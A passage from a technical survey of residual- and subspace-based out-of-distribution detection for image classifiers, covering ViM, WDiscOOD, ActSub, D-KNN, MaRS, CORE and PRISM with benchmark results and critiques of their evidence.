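2. Compute the eigenvectors of $X^{\top}X$ from the features X of 200,000 training images. The first D span the principal space, with D = 1,000 for networks with more than 1,500 features and 512 for the others. The remaining eigenvectors form the matrix R.
3. Take the residual norm, $\lVert RR^{\top}x\rVert$.
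4. Multiply it by a constant α, the average largest logit on the training images divided by their average residual norm. The product is the "virtual logit", which on average is as large as the largest real logit.
5. Add the virtual logit to the real ones as if it belonged to an extra class, and apply the softmax. The probability of the extra class is the OOD score.

The softmax is very sensitive to the size of its inputs, so without the scaling, a small residual would have almost no effect next to the largest logit.

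Writing v for the virtual logit and S for the sum of the exponentials of the real logits, the score is $e^{v}/(S+e^{v})$. It rises whenever v − ln S rises, so it ranks inputs in the same order as

$$\alpha\lVert RR^{\top}x\rVert-\ln\sum_{i=1}^{C}e^{l_i}.$$

ViM is therefore the scaled residual minus the energy, if "energy" means the log-sum, or the scaled residual plus the free energy, with the sign used earlier. Suppose α = 2 and the logits are 8, 2 and 1. An image with a residual of 3 has a virtual logit of 6 and a ViM score of 0.12. If the residual is 5 instead, the score is 0.88.

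### Results on ImageNet

Wang and colleagues tested ViM on six ready-made classifiers, with ImageNet-1K as the ID dataset. The table shows AUROC, in percent, for BiT, a residual network trained only on ImageNet-1K. The last column gives the average for a vision transformer (ViT) first trained on the larger ImageNet-21K. Mahalanobis here is the distance to the nearest class mean, and KL Matching compares an image's softmax output with the average output for each class.

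| Score | OpenImage-O | Textures | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O | BiT average | ViT average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 84.77 | 81.09 | 84.47 | 63.59 | 78.48 | 94.90 |
| KL Matching | 88.96 | 86.92 | 92.95 | 65.68 | 83.63 | 90.89 |
| Residual | 80.58 | 97.66 | 76.76 | 81.57 | 84.14 | 92.93 |
| Mahalanobis | 83.10 | 97.33 | 85.70 | 80.37 | 86.62 | 96.02 |
| ViM | 91.54 | 98.92 | 89.30 | 83.87 | 90.91 | 96.23 |

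On BiT, ViM averaged 90.91%, 4.3 points above the best baseline, Mahalanobis. The NuSA ratio, which the team applied without the extra training term, reached 95.50% on Textures, where no score that used only logits or probabilities exceeded 86.92%.

Part of ViM's lead comes from ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 images chosen because a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence. This selection puts any score based on classifier confidence at a disadvantage. Without ImageNet-O, ViM averages 93.3% on BiT and the next-best score, ReAct (energy computed after clipping large feature values), averages 90.3%. ViM's lead over the runner-up is also smaller on the other five networks, at 0.2 to 1.7 points.

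Performance on BiT and the ViT changed only slightly over a wide range of values of D, a result that doesn't follow from the algebra alone.

On BiT, the Residual score is excellent on Textures but worse than the energy score on iNaturalist. Wang and colleagues attribute the iNaturalist result to the score being class-agnostic, because telling an unfamiliar plant from the ImageNet classes requires fine distinctions and a residual contains no information about which class the image resembles. The plant images also have the smallest residuals, averaging 4.65, compared with 5.04 for OpenImage-O, 5.16 for ImageNet-O and 8.16 for Textures. The residual doesn't measure shifts inside the principal space, so small residuals would be expected if much of the plants' novelty lies there.

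But the Residual score is just as class-agnostic on the ViT, where it reaches 98.57% on iNaturalist, level with the largest logit, so being class-agnostic can't be the whole explanation. The same plant photographs have residuals that stand out in the ViT but not in the other network, and the two networks differ in both architecture and training data.

### WDiscOOD and the test on CLIP's image encoder

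ViM needs logits from a classifier, whereas *WDiscOOD* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gets class information from the features, using the labels of the training images.

They first whiten the features, which means transforming the space so that images scatter around their own class mean equally in every direction. Linear discriminant analysis then finds the directions in which the class means differ most relative to the scatter within classes. The leading directions span the discriminative space, and everything perpendicular to them is the residual space. If g(x) and h(x) are the projections of an image's whitened features onto these two spaces, the OOD score is

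$$\min_c\lVert g(x)-g_c\rVert+\alpha\lVert h(x)-\bar h\rVert,$$

where g_c is the mean of class c in the discriminative space and h̄ is the mean of all training images in the residual space.

WDiscOOD's residual space differs from ViM's because WDiscOOD removes the directions that separate the classes, while ViM removes those in which ID features vary most. A high-variance direction that all classes share would belong to ViM's principal space but stay in WDiscOOD's residual space. A shift along it would still count toward WDiscOOD's residual score if it was large compared with the usual spread.

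WDiscOOD also resembles Mahalanobis distance. The means of C classes differ in at most C − 1 directions. For ResNet-50, Chen and colleagues keep 1,000 directions for 1,000 classes, so all the class means coincide in the residual space. The squares of WDiscOOD's two distances then add up to the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, with one covariance matrix shared by all classes. WDiscOOD adds the distances without squaring them and gives the residual distance five times the weight.

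Averaged over six OOD sets, WDiscOOD had an AUROC of 87.23% on ResNet-50, against 86.64% for Mahalanobis and 84.91% for ViM. On a ViT, all three scored about 94.3%, within 0.2 points of each other. The discriminative part alone did better on SUN, Places and iNaturalist, and the residual part alone did better on Textures, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O, a split similar to the one in the ViM results. WDiscOOD's residual also beat the principal-space residual, by 86.56% to 84.01% on ResNet-50 and by 93.72% to 92.44% on the ViT. Removing whitening raised FPR95 on ResNet-50 from about 50% to 75%.

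Because WDiscOOD needs no classifier, the researchers also tested it on CLIP's image encoder. They used a ResNet-50 version, ignored the text encoder, and took the features before the final map into the shared image–text space. WDiscOOD's average AUROC was 75.74%, against 75.31% for Mahalanobis and 67.22% for the distance to the nearest training images. Its FPR95 was 78%. On a ResNet-50 trained by a contrastive method with class labels, the AUROCs of the same three scores were all between 89% and 91%. So CLIP's image features separated ImageNet from the OOD sets much less well on all three scores. The comparison includes neither a residual-only score nor maximum concept matching (MCM), so it doesn't show how much of the weakness comes from the residual.

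### What the test images actually show

In all of these results, an image counts as OOD if it came from an OOD test set. To check whether such images really are OOD, Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images by eye from each common OOD test set for ImageNet-1K and counted those that contained an object from an ImageNet-1K class.

| OOD test set | Images that are really ID |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
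| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist | 2.5% |

Some mistakes concern whole categories, such as the hayfields in Places, which overlap with ImageNet's class for hay. Others are incidental, such as a zebra among the pictures of stripes in Textures. Wang and colleagues had removed four overlapping categories from their copy of Textures, but about 20% of the remaining images were still ID.

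These errors penalise good detectors, because a strong network is more likely to recognise an ID object in the background and accept the image. Removing the mislabelled images from Places cut the FPR95 of a ViT by 19.6% with the largest softmax probability as the score and by 26.3% with Mahalanobis distance, so the original results understated the advantage of the feature-based score. The iNaturalist results need little correction, so labelling errors do not explain the weak performance of Residual on BiT there.

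Bitterwolf and colleagues built a clean test set, NINCO, and found that the ranking of methods on it depended heavily on the network. The best combination they tried was Mahalanobis distance on a ViT pre-trained on ImageNet-21K. ViM also clearly beat the baseline, the largest softmax probability, on that network. On other networks Mahalanobis distance often did worse. Only relative Mahalanobis distance and cosine similarity to the class means improved on the baseline fairly consistently.

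Relative Mahalanobis distance, one of the most dependable scores on NINCO, does not depend on the residual that WDiscOOD uses. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean, measured with the within-class covariance, minus the squared distance to the overall mean, measured with the covariance of all the data. In WDiscOOD's residual space, the class means coincide and the two covariances are equal, so the two terms cancel. The score's success suggests that, for ordinary photographs of things that resemble ImageNet classes, the residual may often add more noise than information.

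Even the best combination missed most images in some classes. It accepted as in-distribution 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier tended to mistake for sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, which the classifier mistook for bagels. A similar ViT with ImageNet-21K labels identified 92% of the seals as fur seals, so such networks can recognize them.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also made 17 sets of simple synthetic images, which they call unit tests. A detector failed a test if it accepted more than 10% of the images. ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. On a ConvNeXt without extra pre-training, ViM and Mahalanobis accepted every plain black, white and grey image, which a blocked or broken camera could produce, while the softmax baseline accepted none.

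### Different networks, different winners

Published AUROC scores for the same detector can differ by about 40 percentage points even when the architecture and test set are the same. For a ResNet-50 with ImageNet-1K as ID and iNaturalist as OOD, Chen and colleagues report an AUROC of 95.4% for Mahalanobis distance and 50.9% for energy. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisit PCA-based technique for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report 52.7% for Mahalanobis distance and 90.0% for energy. The scores for ViM differ less, at 93.4% and 87.1% respectively.

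The two teams probably used publicly released weights from different training recipes. Results also depend on the details of the detectors. When Wang and colleagues included earlier layers in the Mahalanobis score, its average on BiT fell from 87% to 56%. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Krumpl and colleagues compared more than 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained with different recipes and found that no detector was best on every network.

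*A Systematic Analysis* (2025) compares 22 scores to find out which properties of a network favour which detectors. Its two main architectures are VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and a fine-tuned ViT. The ID sets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet. The study groups the OOD sets into near, middle and far by their distance from the ID images in CLIP's embedding space. For each condition, it lists the scores that are statistically tied with the best one.

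On VGG-13, the energy and largest-logit scores performed best on near-OOD images, while scores that compare a feature vector with class means, decision boundaries or neighbours performed best on more distant images. On the ViT, residual-type scores were among the best at every distance. No single score was best on near-OOD images, but PCA reconstruction error and ViM were among the best. On images at a middle distance, a nonlinear version of the reconstruction error performed best for three of the four ID sets. On far-OOD images, Residual and ViM were among the best.

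The study links this pattern to neural collapse, the tendency of a well-trained classifier to pack each class tightly around its mean and align its weight vectors with the class means. Collapse was strong in VGG-13 and weak in the ViT. One measure of misalignment between class means and weights ranged from 0.03 to 0.13 for VGG-13 and from 0.85 to 1.27 for the ViT. Networks with similar collapse measurements tended to have similar detector rankings, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70. The pattern may arise because the weights of a collapsed classifier already describe the ID data well, so a residual has less to add.

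The two architectures also differ in pre-training, so the comparison doesn't show whether residual scores benefit from transformers, pre-training or weak collapse itself. The link also isn't a reliable way to choose a detector for an arbitrary network. A predictor fitted to VGG-13 picked good shortlists for ResNet-18, but its shortlists for ImageNet models and fine-tuned ViTs did about as well as random ones of the same size.

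A weakness of residuals is that they ignore class information, so the study also tested a separate principal space for each class, measuring the reconstruction error in the space of the predicted class. This beat the ordinary PCA reconstruction error in all 32 comparisons on convolutional networks and in 26 of 32 on the ViT.

### Vector length as a confounder

A raw residual mixes two quantities. If θ is the angle between the centred feature vector x − μ and the principal space, then

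$$\lVert r(x)\rVert=\lVert x-\mu\rVert\,\sin\theta.$$

Guan and colleagues used this identity to explain why the reconstruction errors of ID and OOD images largely overlapped in their tests. They reduced the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 to 256 principal components and compared ImageNet images with those from iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. The ID images had smaller angles, as expected, but their feature vectors were longer, and the two effects tended to cancel. For example, an ID vector of length 20 with sin θ = 0.5 and an OOD vector of length 16 with sin θ = 0.625 both have a residual of 10.

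Training probably causes the difference in length. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, argue that training pushes the features of known classes outwards into a regular, widely spaced arrangement, which leaves OOD features nearer the origin. *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found the same problem in a different kind of detector, which trains a network to reconstruct features. Short vectors tend to have small reconstruction errors whether they are familiar or not.

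Guan and colleagues divide the error by the length of the original feature vector. ID images then had smaller errors than each of the four OOD sets, but the separation was weak. They therefore multiply the log-sum of the logits by one minus the normalised error. The logits bring back useful information about length, because longer vectors usually have larger logits, which count as evidence that an image is ID. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) instead measures the error after a nonlinear transformation of the features. When both errors were combined with the same other scores, the nonlinear one did better than the normalised linear one on almost every OOD set. Its successor, *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), supplied the nonlinear score that performed best on the ViT in *A Systematic Analysis*. Linear reconstruction error is still used, for instance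 in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026).

Mahalanobis distance also works better with normalised features. In *A Systematic Analysis*, the normalised version beat the plain one in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the ViT. On ImageNet models, it was the best of all the scores in 34% of cases, against 6% for the plain version.

Feature-vector length may also explain why ViM accepts blank images. A feature vector at ViM's shifted origin has a residual of zero and 1,000 logits of zero, so its ViM score is 1/1,001. An ID image whose virtual logit equals its largest real logit scores close to 0.5 if the other logits are small. Lower scores indicate ID inputs, so ViM would rate a feature vector near this origin as more likely to be ID than a typical ID image. Bitterwolf and colleagues did not test whether black or grey images produce such vectors,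 but cosine scores, which ignore length, failed several unit tests on only 7 of the 26 networks.

CLIP's final embeddings all have length one, so differences in length can't confound a residual measured from the origin. Chen and colleagues, however, use CLIP features from before this normalisation. As the unit-length algebra showed, dividing by length also lets content inside the principal space change the residual.

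### Tests that need only the weights

ViM, WDiscOOD and Mahalanobis distance all need features from training images, which a user who downloads a model may not have. NuSA's ratio needs only the weights if the user leaves out the special training. *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) refines the same idea in a method called ClaFR. ClaFR applies a singular value decomposition to the classifier's weight matrix, which gives perpendicular directions ordered by how strongly they affect the logits. It keeps enough leading directions to account for about 90% of the sum of the singular values. It then scales the feature vector to length one and projects it onto these directions. The score is the length of the projection, and a low score indicates an OOD image.

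ClaFR's score would equal the NuSA ratio if it kept every direction with a non-zero singular value. It drops the directions with small singular values, which also makes it usable on networks with more classes than features. In those networks, the null space may contain only the zero vector, in which case the NuSA ratio is 1 for every image.

On a ResNet-50, ClaFR's average AUROC over five OOD sets was about 89%, compared with about 87% for the best competitor and 83.6% for ViM. ClaFR led the next-best method by 0.8 points on MobileNet and by about 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. So a weights-only test can match tests that use training data, at least on convolutional networks. The user still needs some ID images to set the threshold. ActSub, from *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025), splits features with the same kind of decomposition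 but uses both parts.

Other tests measure how a network transforms its input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) estimates how smoothly a representation changes from one layer to the next, and needs the weights but no training data. A forum post, *how 2 tell if ur input is out of distribution*, proposes nudging the input slightly and measuring how far an internal vector turns. Its author reasons that a network gives more of its representation space to the inputs it learned to handle, so a vector that barely turns suggests an unfamiliar input. One commenter objected that a network could easily respond quickly to some familiar inputs and slowly to others, and that a demonstration on four pictures is weak evidence.

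## Benchmark tests of scores that reweight or combine subspaces

Most of the scores described so far reduce the residual to a single length. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 use more of the information in it. They change which directions belong to the residual, how much weight each direction gets, or the point from which they measure it. Most of these methods also add a second score for the rest of the feature vector.

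### Sorting directions by their effect on the logits

ActSub uses the same singular value decomposition of the classifier's weights as ClaFR, but it scores both parts of the feature vector. Zöngür and colleagues call the directions that strongly affect the logits decisive and the rest, including the null space, insignificant. The method has five steps.

1. Order the feature directions by their singular values, so that the decisive ones come first.
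2. Choose the number of decisive directions so that the two parts of the training vectors have about the same average length.
3. Compare the insignificant part of a new image with those of a random 10% of the training images. If c is the average cosine similarity to the closest ones, the first score is −log(1 − c).
4. Apply SCALE to the decisive part. SCALE multiplies a feature vector by a factor that depends on how much of its total lies in its largest coordinates. The log-sum of the resulting logits is the second score.
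5. Raise the first score to a power λ and multiply it by the second. A low product marks an OOD image.

Zöngür and colleagues expect the insignificant part to help most on far-OOD images. Training on class labels pushes features towards the class directions, even for unfamiliar images, so the decisive parts of their features tend to resemble those of ID images. The loss has no gradient along directions that leave the logits unchanged. The researchers infer that the network behaves along these directions like a randomly initialised one, whose features can be useful for other tasks. That inference seems too strong, because training still changes the earlier layers that produce the features.

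They argue that SCALE and similar methods should use only the decisive part of a feature vector. Two vectors can have the same logits but different largest coordinates because their insignificant parts differ, and SCALE then treats them differently without good reason. Removing the insignificant part first prevents this and leaves mostly information about content, which matters most for near-OOD images.

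The team tested both ideas on a ResNet-50 with ImageNet-1K as ID. On the far-OOD sets (iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O), the cosine score from step 3 had an average AUROC of 92.7% on the insignificant part, 87.8% on the whole vector and 76.3% on the decisive part. On the near-OOD sets (NINCO and SSB-hard), it averaged 71.8% on the whole vector, 70.2% on the decisive part and 67.5% on the insignificant part. The decisive part had a clear near-OOD advantage only with SCALE. Restricting SCALE to that part raised near-OOD AUROC from 81.4% to 84.9%, but lowered far-OOD AUROC from 96.5% to 93.6%.

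The evidence for using the insignificant part is weaker on other networks. On MobileNetV2, the cosine score computed from this part reached 96.4% on Textures but only 65% to 73% on iNaturalist, SUN and Places. On a vision transformer (ViT), the full method matched ViM on near-OOD images and scored two points lower on far-OOD images. ActSub also needs some OOD images to choose λ.

The insignificant directions can have high variance. Moving along one of them adds an equal amount to every logit, which leaves the softmax unchanged. In the ResNet-50, this direction lies largely along high-variance principal components, especially the first, so a residual test would discard it.

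To measure how much this matters, Zöngür and colleagues applied their cosine score to an ordinary PCA residual. With 512 principal components, far-OOD AUROC was 71.6%. Forcing the softmax-invariant direction into the residual raised it to 90.6%. Far-OOD images may shift along this dominant direction, where an ordinary residual can't detect the shift. The gain may also come from the residual's length. A cosine doesn't depend on that length, but adding one large component makes the angle depend on it again. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

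### Small residuals next to large distances

A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from an image's feature vector to the k-th closest training vector. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* that large differences along high-variance directions mask small but informative differences in the residual.

Suppose ID images typically lie 1.0 from their neighbours in the principal space, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 0.05 from them in the residual space, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A new image has the usual distance in the principal space but a residual distance of 0.15, ten standard deviations above the typical value. By the Pythagorean theorem, its total distance is 1.011 instead of the usual 1.001, so a score based on the total would miss it.

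Their method, D-KNN, measures the two distances separately:

1. Scale the feature vector to length one, subtract the training mean, and project the result onto the principal space and the residual space.
2. Add the mean back to each projection and scale each to length one again.
3. In each space, measure the distance to the k-th nearest training image.
4. Subtract the average ID distance and divide by the ID standard deviation.
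5. Average the two results.

In the example, the residual space contributes 10 and the principal space 0, so the final score is 5.

Peng and colleagues report that the principal space of a WideResNet holds 28 times as much variance as the residual space for CIFAR-10, and 490 times as much for CIFAR-100. A ratio of 490 would put 99.8% of the variance in the principal space, but for CIFAR-100 their detector, D-KNN, keeps only enough components to explain 95%, which would give a ratio of about 19. The imbalance that D-KNN corrects is therefore probably much smaller than 490 to 1.

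The paper also contains a proof that detection errors vanish as ID distances become more uniform. The proof assumes that OOD distances stay larger on average by a fixed amount, which is already much of the separation a detector needs. The proof also bounds only the share of ID images above the threshold, so many OOD images could still fall below it.

The reported fall in FPR95 from 31.3% with the ordinary nearest-neighbour score to 2.3% comes from a single test, with CIFAR-100 as ID and MNIST's handwritten digits as OOD. Energy, the largest logit and ReAct had an FPR95 of about 0.01% on the same test, so the digits were hard to detect only with some distance-based scores. The gain also depends on the network. With a ResNet-18, FPR95 on MNIST fell from 83.5% to 54.9%, but with a DenseNet it rose from 1.6% to 5.5%.

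The averages are better evidence for D-KNN. For CIFAR-100 on the WideResNet, it lowered average FPR95 over seven OOD sets from 36.8% to 26.7%, the best result in the comparison. For CIFAR-10, it lowered the average from 30.3% to 17.5%, though ViM was close at 18.4%. Neither average includes a near-OOD test such as CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

On ImageNet, average FPR95 fell only from 57.1% to 54.6%, and ReAct did slightly better at 53.6%. D-KNN did better than the ordinary neighbour score on iNaturalist (47.0% against 62.6%) but worse on Textures (15.9% against 11.9%) and ImageNet-O (74.5% against 64.9%). The Textures result is odd if the residual mainly helps with unusual surface patterns, as the ViM and ActSub results suggest.

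Peng and colleagues also present D-KNN as a monitor for failing sensors. On images with Gaussian noise, they report an AUROC of 94.9% for D-KNN, compared with 93.4% for the ordinary neighbour score and 79.7% for the baseline, the largest softmax probability.

### Unequal directions within the residual

D-KNN rescales the residual space as a whole. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, rescale each direction within it. They worked with medical images and general-purpose vision models whose weights they left unchanged. An autoencoder, a small network trained on ID embeddings, compresses an embedding z to 128 numbers and reconstructs it as ẑ. The residual is r = z − ẑ, and the score is its squared Mahalanobis length,

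$$r^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}r=\sum_i\frac{(u_i^{\top}r)^2}{\lambda_i},$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of ID residuals, with eigenvectors uᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ.

The team checked whether residuals are uneven enough for this weighting to matter. They used images of cells in stained tissue as ID and images of breast cells from another kind of medical test as OOD. More than 90% of the variance in ID residuals lay in fewer than a third of the directions. For each direction, they divided the average squared OOD deviation by the average squared ID deviation. This ratio was on average 1.64 times as large in the low-variance directions as in the high-variance ones. Even the plain PCA residual had an AUROC of 100% on this OOD set, so the measurement doesn't show whether the pattern holds for OOD images that are harder to detect.

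Di Salvo and colleagues ran five tests for the main comparison. Three used the tissue cells as ID, with OOD images from other scanners, from other cancers and species, or from unrelated kinds of cell imaging. The other two compared adult with child chest X-rays and one group of skin lesions with another. Mahalanobis++ is the class-wise Mahalanobis distance on embeddings scaled to length one.

| Score | AUROC, near-OOD cells | AUROC, all five tests | FPR95, all five tests |
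|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, plain residual length | 77.8% | 81.6% | 50.7% |
| PCA, plain residual length | 82.9% | 85.0% | 45.3% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 83.8% | 85.3% | 43.6% |
| MaRS | 83.4% | 86.0% | 42.7% |

Weighting the directions raised the autoencoder's average AUROC by 4.5 points. But the plain PCA residual scored only one point lower than MaRS, so much of the weighting's benefit may come from correcting a poor autoencoder residual. The comparison doesn't include a weighted PCA residual, which would have been the natural control.

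MaRS's lead over Mahalanobis++ was also statistically significant across three runs of the five tests. But the Mahalanobis++ results are identical in every run, so the 15 pairs are far from independent, and a lead of 0.7 points is modest evidence. On the skin lesions, every method scored below 60%.

An autoencoder, unlike a projection, may also reconstruct an embedding badly after a shift along a dominant direction, so MaRS could detect some shifts that a PCA residual can't.

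### Residuals measured from a class

All of these residuals ignore which class an image resembles. Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Out of Distribution Samples using Class Centered Residual Energy*, bring the class into the residual itself. They fit one PCA to the variation within classes and discard the leading directions. If P holds those directions and μ_c is the mean of the selected class, the class-centred residual and its energy are

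$$r_c=(I-PP^{\top})(x-\mu_c),\qquad \lVert r_c\rVert^2 .$$

A second score measures how well the class-centred residual agrees with the classifier's weight vector for that class.

Within-class PCA changes which directions count as low-variance. Suppose two classes lie far apart along some direction, but the images within each class hardly vary along it. Ordinary PCA puts that direction in the principal subspace, while within-class PCA puts it in the residual subspace. An image between the two classes can then have a large residual, even though it is unusual along a direction in the ordinary principal subspace. This may explain how the method can work, as Gul and colleagues say it does, when OOD images have high energy in the dominant subspaces. They report better AUROC and FPR95 than strong baselines on both convolutional networks and transformers. Since the method combines two signals, that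 improvement alone doesn't show how much the residual contributes.

*CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) uses the residual's direction instead of its length. It removes the part of the feature vector that lies along the predicted class's weight vector and keeps the rest, z⊥. For each class, it averages z⊥ over about 13 training images to get a typical direction. It then computes the cosine between a new image's z⊥ and the typical direction of its predicted class. The score is the sum of this cosine and the log-sum of the logits, after both are put on a common scale.

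CORE averaged 84.9% AUROC over five combinations of network and ID dataset, against 83.6% for Mahalanobis++ and 80.6% for energy. It ranked first in three of the five. The predicted class's logit doesn't depend on z⊥, but the other logits do, so Yang and colleagues' description of z⊥ as everything the classifier discards is true only for the predicted class's logit. CORE's two scores are also somewhat correlated, at 0.30 to 0.40, so they don't fail entirely independently.

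### Combining both distances across layers

PRISM pairs the residual with a distance inside the principal space, like the T² and Q charts in factories, but measures that distance from the nearest class. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, begin by combining several layers, because the most informative layer varies with the kind of OOD image. The method works as follows:

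1. Take the outputs of several layers, from early to late, and average each over all image positions to get one vector per layer.
2. Scale each vector to length one and join them into a single long vector.
3. Fit a PCA with 512 components to the long vectors of the training images.
4. Inside the principal space, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean.
5. Multiply that distance by the squared length of the residual. A high product marks an OOD image.

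Joining the layers before the PCA removes the need for OOD images to set each layer's weight. The researchers show that weights tuned on OOD images are unstable. Weights tuned on one medical OOD set favoured early layers, those tuned on another favoured middle layers, and those for ImageNet favoured later ones.

Because the two terms multiply, a small residual can offset a large distance inside the principal space. For example, an image with four times the usual in-subspace distance and a quarter of the usual squared residual gets an ordinary score. This seems to have had little effect on detection in practice, since adding the two terms on a common scale gave an average AUROC of 93.2%, compared with 93.5% for the product.

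Krumpl and colleagues compared PRISM with 22 other detectors on natural photographs, medical images and industrial inspection images. PRISM had the highest average AUROC at 93.9%, followed by Mahalanobis++ at 89.1%. The average gives equal weight to near-OOD, far-OOD and "extreme-OOD" images, such as handwritten digits for an ImageNet classifier, so it is a poor measure of performance on the hardest cases.

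Average AUROC varied only between 93.0% and 93.5% as the number of principal components ranged from 128 to 768. On the medical images, however, AUROC fell from 95.2% with 256 components to 93.5% with 768. The larger principal space may have included some of the directions in which those OOD images differ from in-distribution images.

### Confident false accepts

Krumpl and colleagues also looked at OOD images that PRISM scored as strongly in-distribution. For each image, they found the ID class whose mean was nearest in the principal space.

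Many of the ImageNet errors were arguably correct matches. PRISM matched a cruise liner to "ocean liner" and a hot-air balloon to "balloon". An image labelled "black olives" showed a whole pizza, and PRISM matched it to "pizza". In Textures, PRISM matched a striped pattern to "zebra" and a freckled one to "banana".

Other errors came from the rest of the scene. A picture of a child drinking a glass of milk was classified as "ice lolly", probably because the child takes up most of the picture. A picture of a giant clam with a snorkel visible in the background was classified as "snorkel".

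The medical and industrial errors had less to do with overlapping labels. A network trained on video of keyhole surgery tended to assign OOD images with tool-like shapes to the closest instrument class, and other OOD images to the broad class for no instrument. Blur and other recording artefacts also caused confusion. In an almond-sorting task, only one ID class was mostly white, and white OOD objects were harder to detect.

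These examples fit the idea that a novel image can lie in an ordinary part of the principal space, near a class that shares its shape, colour or setting. But they are selected cases, given without counts. The analysis doesn't give the two terms separately either, so it can't show whether the novelty was absent from the residual or just too small to matter.

### Near-OOD and far-OOD images

For large changes in appearance, the methods broadly agree that directions outside the main class evidence are useful. The near-OOD results are much less favourable. Krumpl and colleagues' results for a ResNet-50 with ImageNet-1K as ID include the plain residual length from ViM, here called Residual:

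| OOD set | Group | Residual | Mahalanobis++ | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | near | 55.3% | 75.4% | 68.8% |
| NINCO | near | 69.8% | 86.4% | 83.4% |
| OpenImage-O | far | 87.6% | 90.5% | 91.4% |
| iNaturalist | far | 90.3% | 91.8% | 93.6% |
| Textures | far | 94.4% | 94.7% | 97.8% |
| MNIST | extreme | 99.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% |

Residual trails Mahalanobis++ by 20 points on SSB-hard and 17 on NINCO, but by less than 3 on the far-OOD sets, and it leads on MNIST. The way OpenOOD chose its near-OOD sets lowers every method's scores on them, but it doesn't explain why Residual's scores fall so much further. PRISM includes an in-subspace distance but still scores lower than Mahalanobis++ on both near-OOD sets.

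The ViT in these tests was trained only on ImageNet-1K, and its Residual score reached 82.8% on iNaturalist. Wang and colleagues tested a ViT pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, which reached 98.6%. This suggests that their strong result came more from the pre-training data than from the transformer architecture.

With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, Residual had an AUROC of 44.6%, so the OOD images tended to have shorter residuals than the ID images. Energy reached 79.2% and PRISM 70.6%. Residual did poorly on this network in general, reaching only 59.2% on MNIST, so the similarity between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 can't fully explain its low score.

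Residuals sometimes work on near-OOD images. For the network trained on keyhole surgery, the near-OOD sets show similar operations with other instruments and procedures. Residual reached 77.0% on them, while Mahalanobis++ reached only 56.5%. On the far-OOD sets, which come from other areas of medicine, Residual fell to 57.3%. Differences between recordings may leave traces in low-variance directions even when the scenes look similar to a person. SSB-hard and NINCO, where residuals failed, contain new objects in ordinary photographs, which may lack such traces.

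D-KNN is a partial exception for photographs, because its AUROC on NINCO was 89.1%, compared with 86.1% for the ordinary neighbour score. But D-KNN always uses the principal space as well as the residual space, and Peng and colleagues give no results for the residual space alone.

### Where the gains come from

ActSub and PRISM are the two methods that have separate results for each term. In ActSub, the residual-type term is the cosine score on the insignificant part, and the other term is the SCALE score on the decisive part. In PRISM, the residual-type term is the squared residual, and the other is the in-subspace distance. All values are AUROC.

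| Test | Other term alone | Residual-type term alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActSub, ImageNet near-OOD | 84.9% | 67.5% | 84.2% |
| ActSub, ImageNet far-OOD | 93.6% | 92.7% | 97.0% |
| PRISM, ImageNet, all OOD | 89.9% | 76.4% | 89.9% |
| PRISM, medical | 91.4% | 95.7% | 94.9% |
| PRISM, industrial | 95.2% | 93.8% | 95.7% |

On ImageNet, the residual-type term adds 3.4 points to AUROC in ActSub's far-OOD test but nothing in the near-OOD test or in PRISM's overall average. It still lowers FPR95 by about 4 points in the near-OOD test and 3 points in PRISM's average. The residual does better alone than with the other term only on the medical images. A user with medical images might therefore get better results by dropping the in-subspace distance, but would need OOD examples to know that in advance.

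Adding a residual to a plain class score gives similar results. The 2024 version of *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports MobileNet results for energy combined with Guan and colleagues' normalised PCA error. The combination raised average AUROC over four OOD sets from 84.9% to 87.2%. Most of the gain came from Textures, where AUROC rose from 85.0% to 91.7%, while iNaturalist and Places each gained less than one point.

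Most of PRISM's lead over older detectors comes from joining layers, which is unrelated to its use of residuals. Mahalanobis++ on the last layer had an average AUROC of 88.4% over the three large benchmarks. Mahalanobis distance on the joined layers, without splitting them into subspaces, reached 92.8%, and the full method reached 93.5%. Joining the layers accounts for about 4.4 of the 5.1 points gained, and scoring the two subspaces separately accounts for the other 0.7.

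## Benchmark tests on CLIP and its successors

For an image classifier, the alternatives to a residual score are scores based on logits and class means. CLIP-type models also allow scores based on text, because the user can describe the known classes, and even the unknown ones, in words. Residual and text-based scores need different inputs, so comparing them means little unless readers know what each detector was given.

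### Names only, a few images, or all of them

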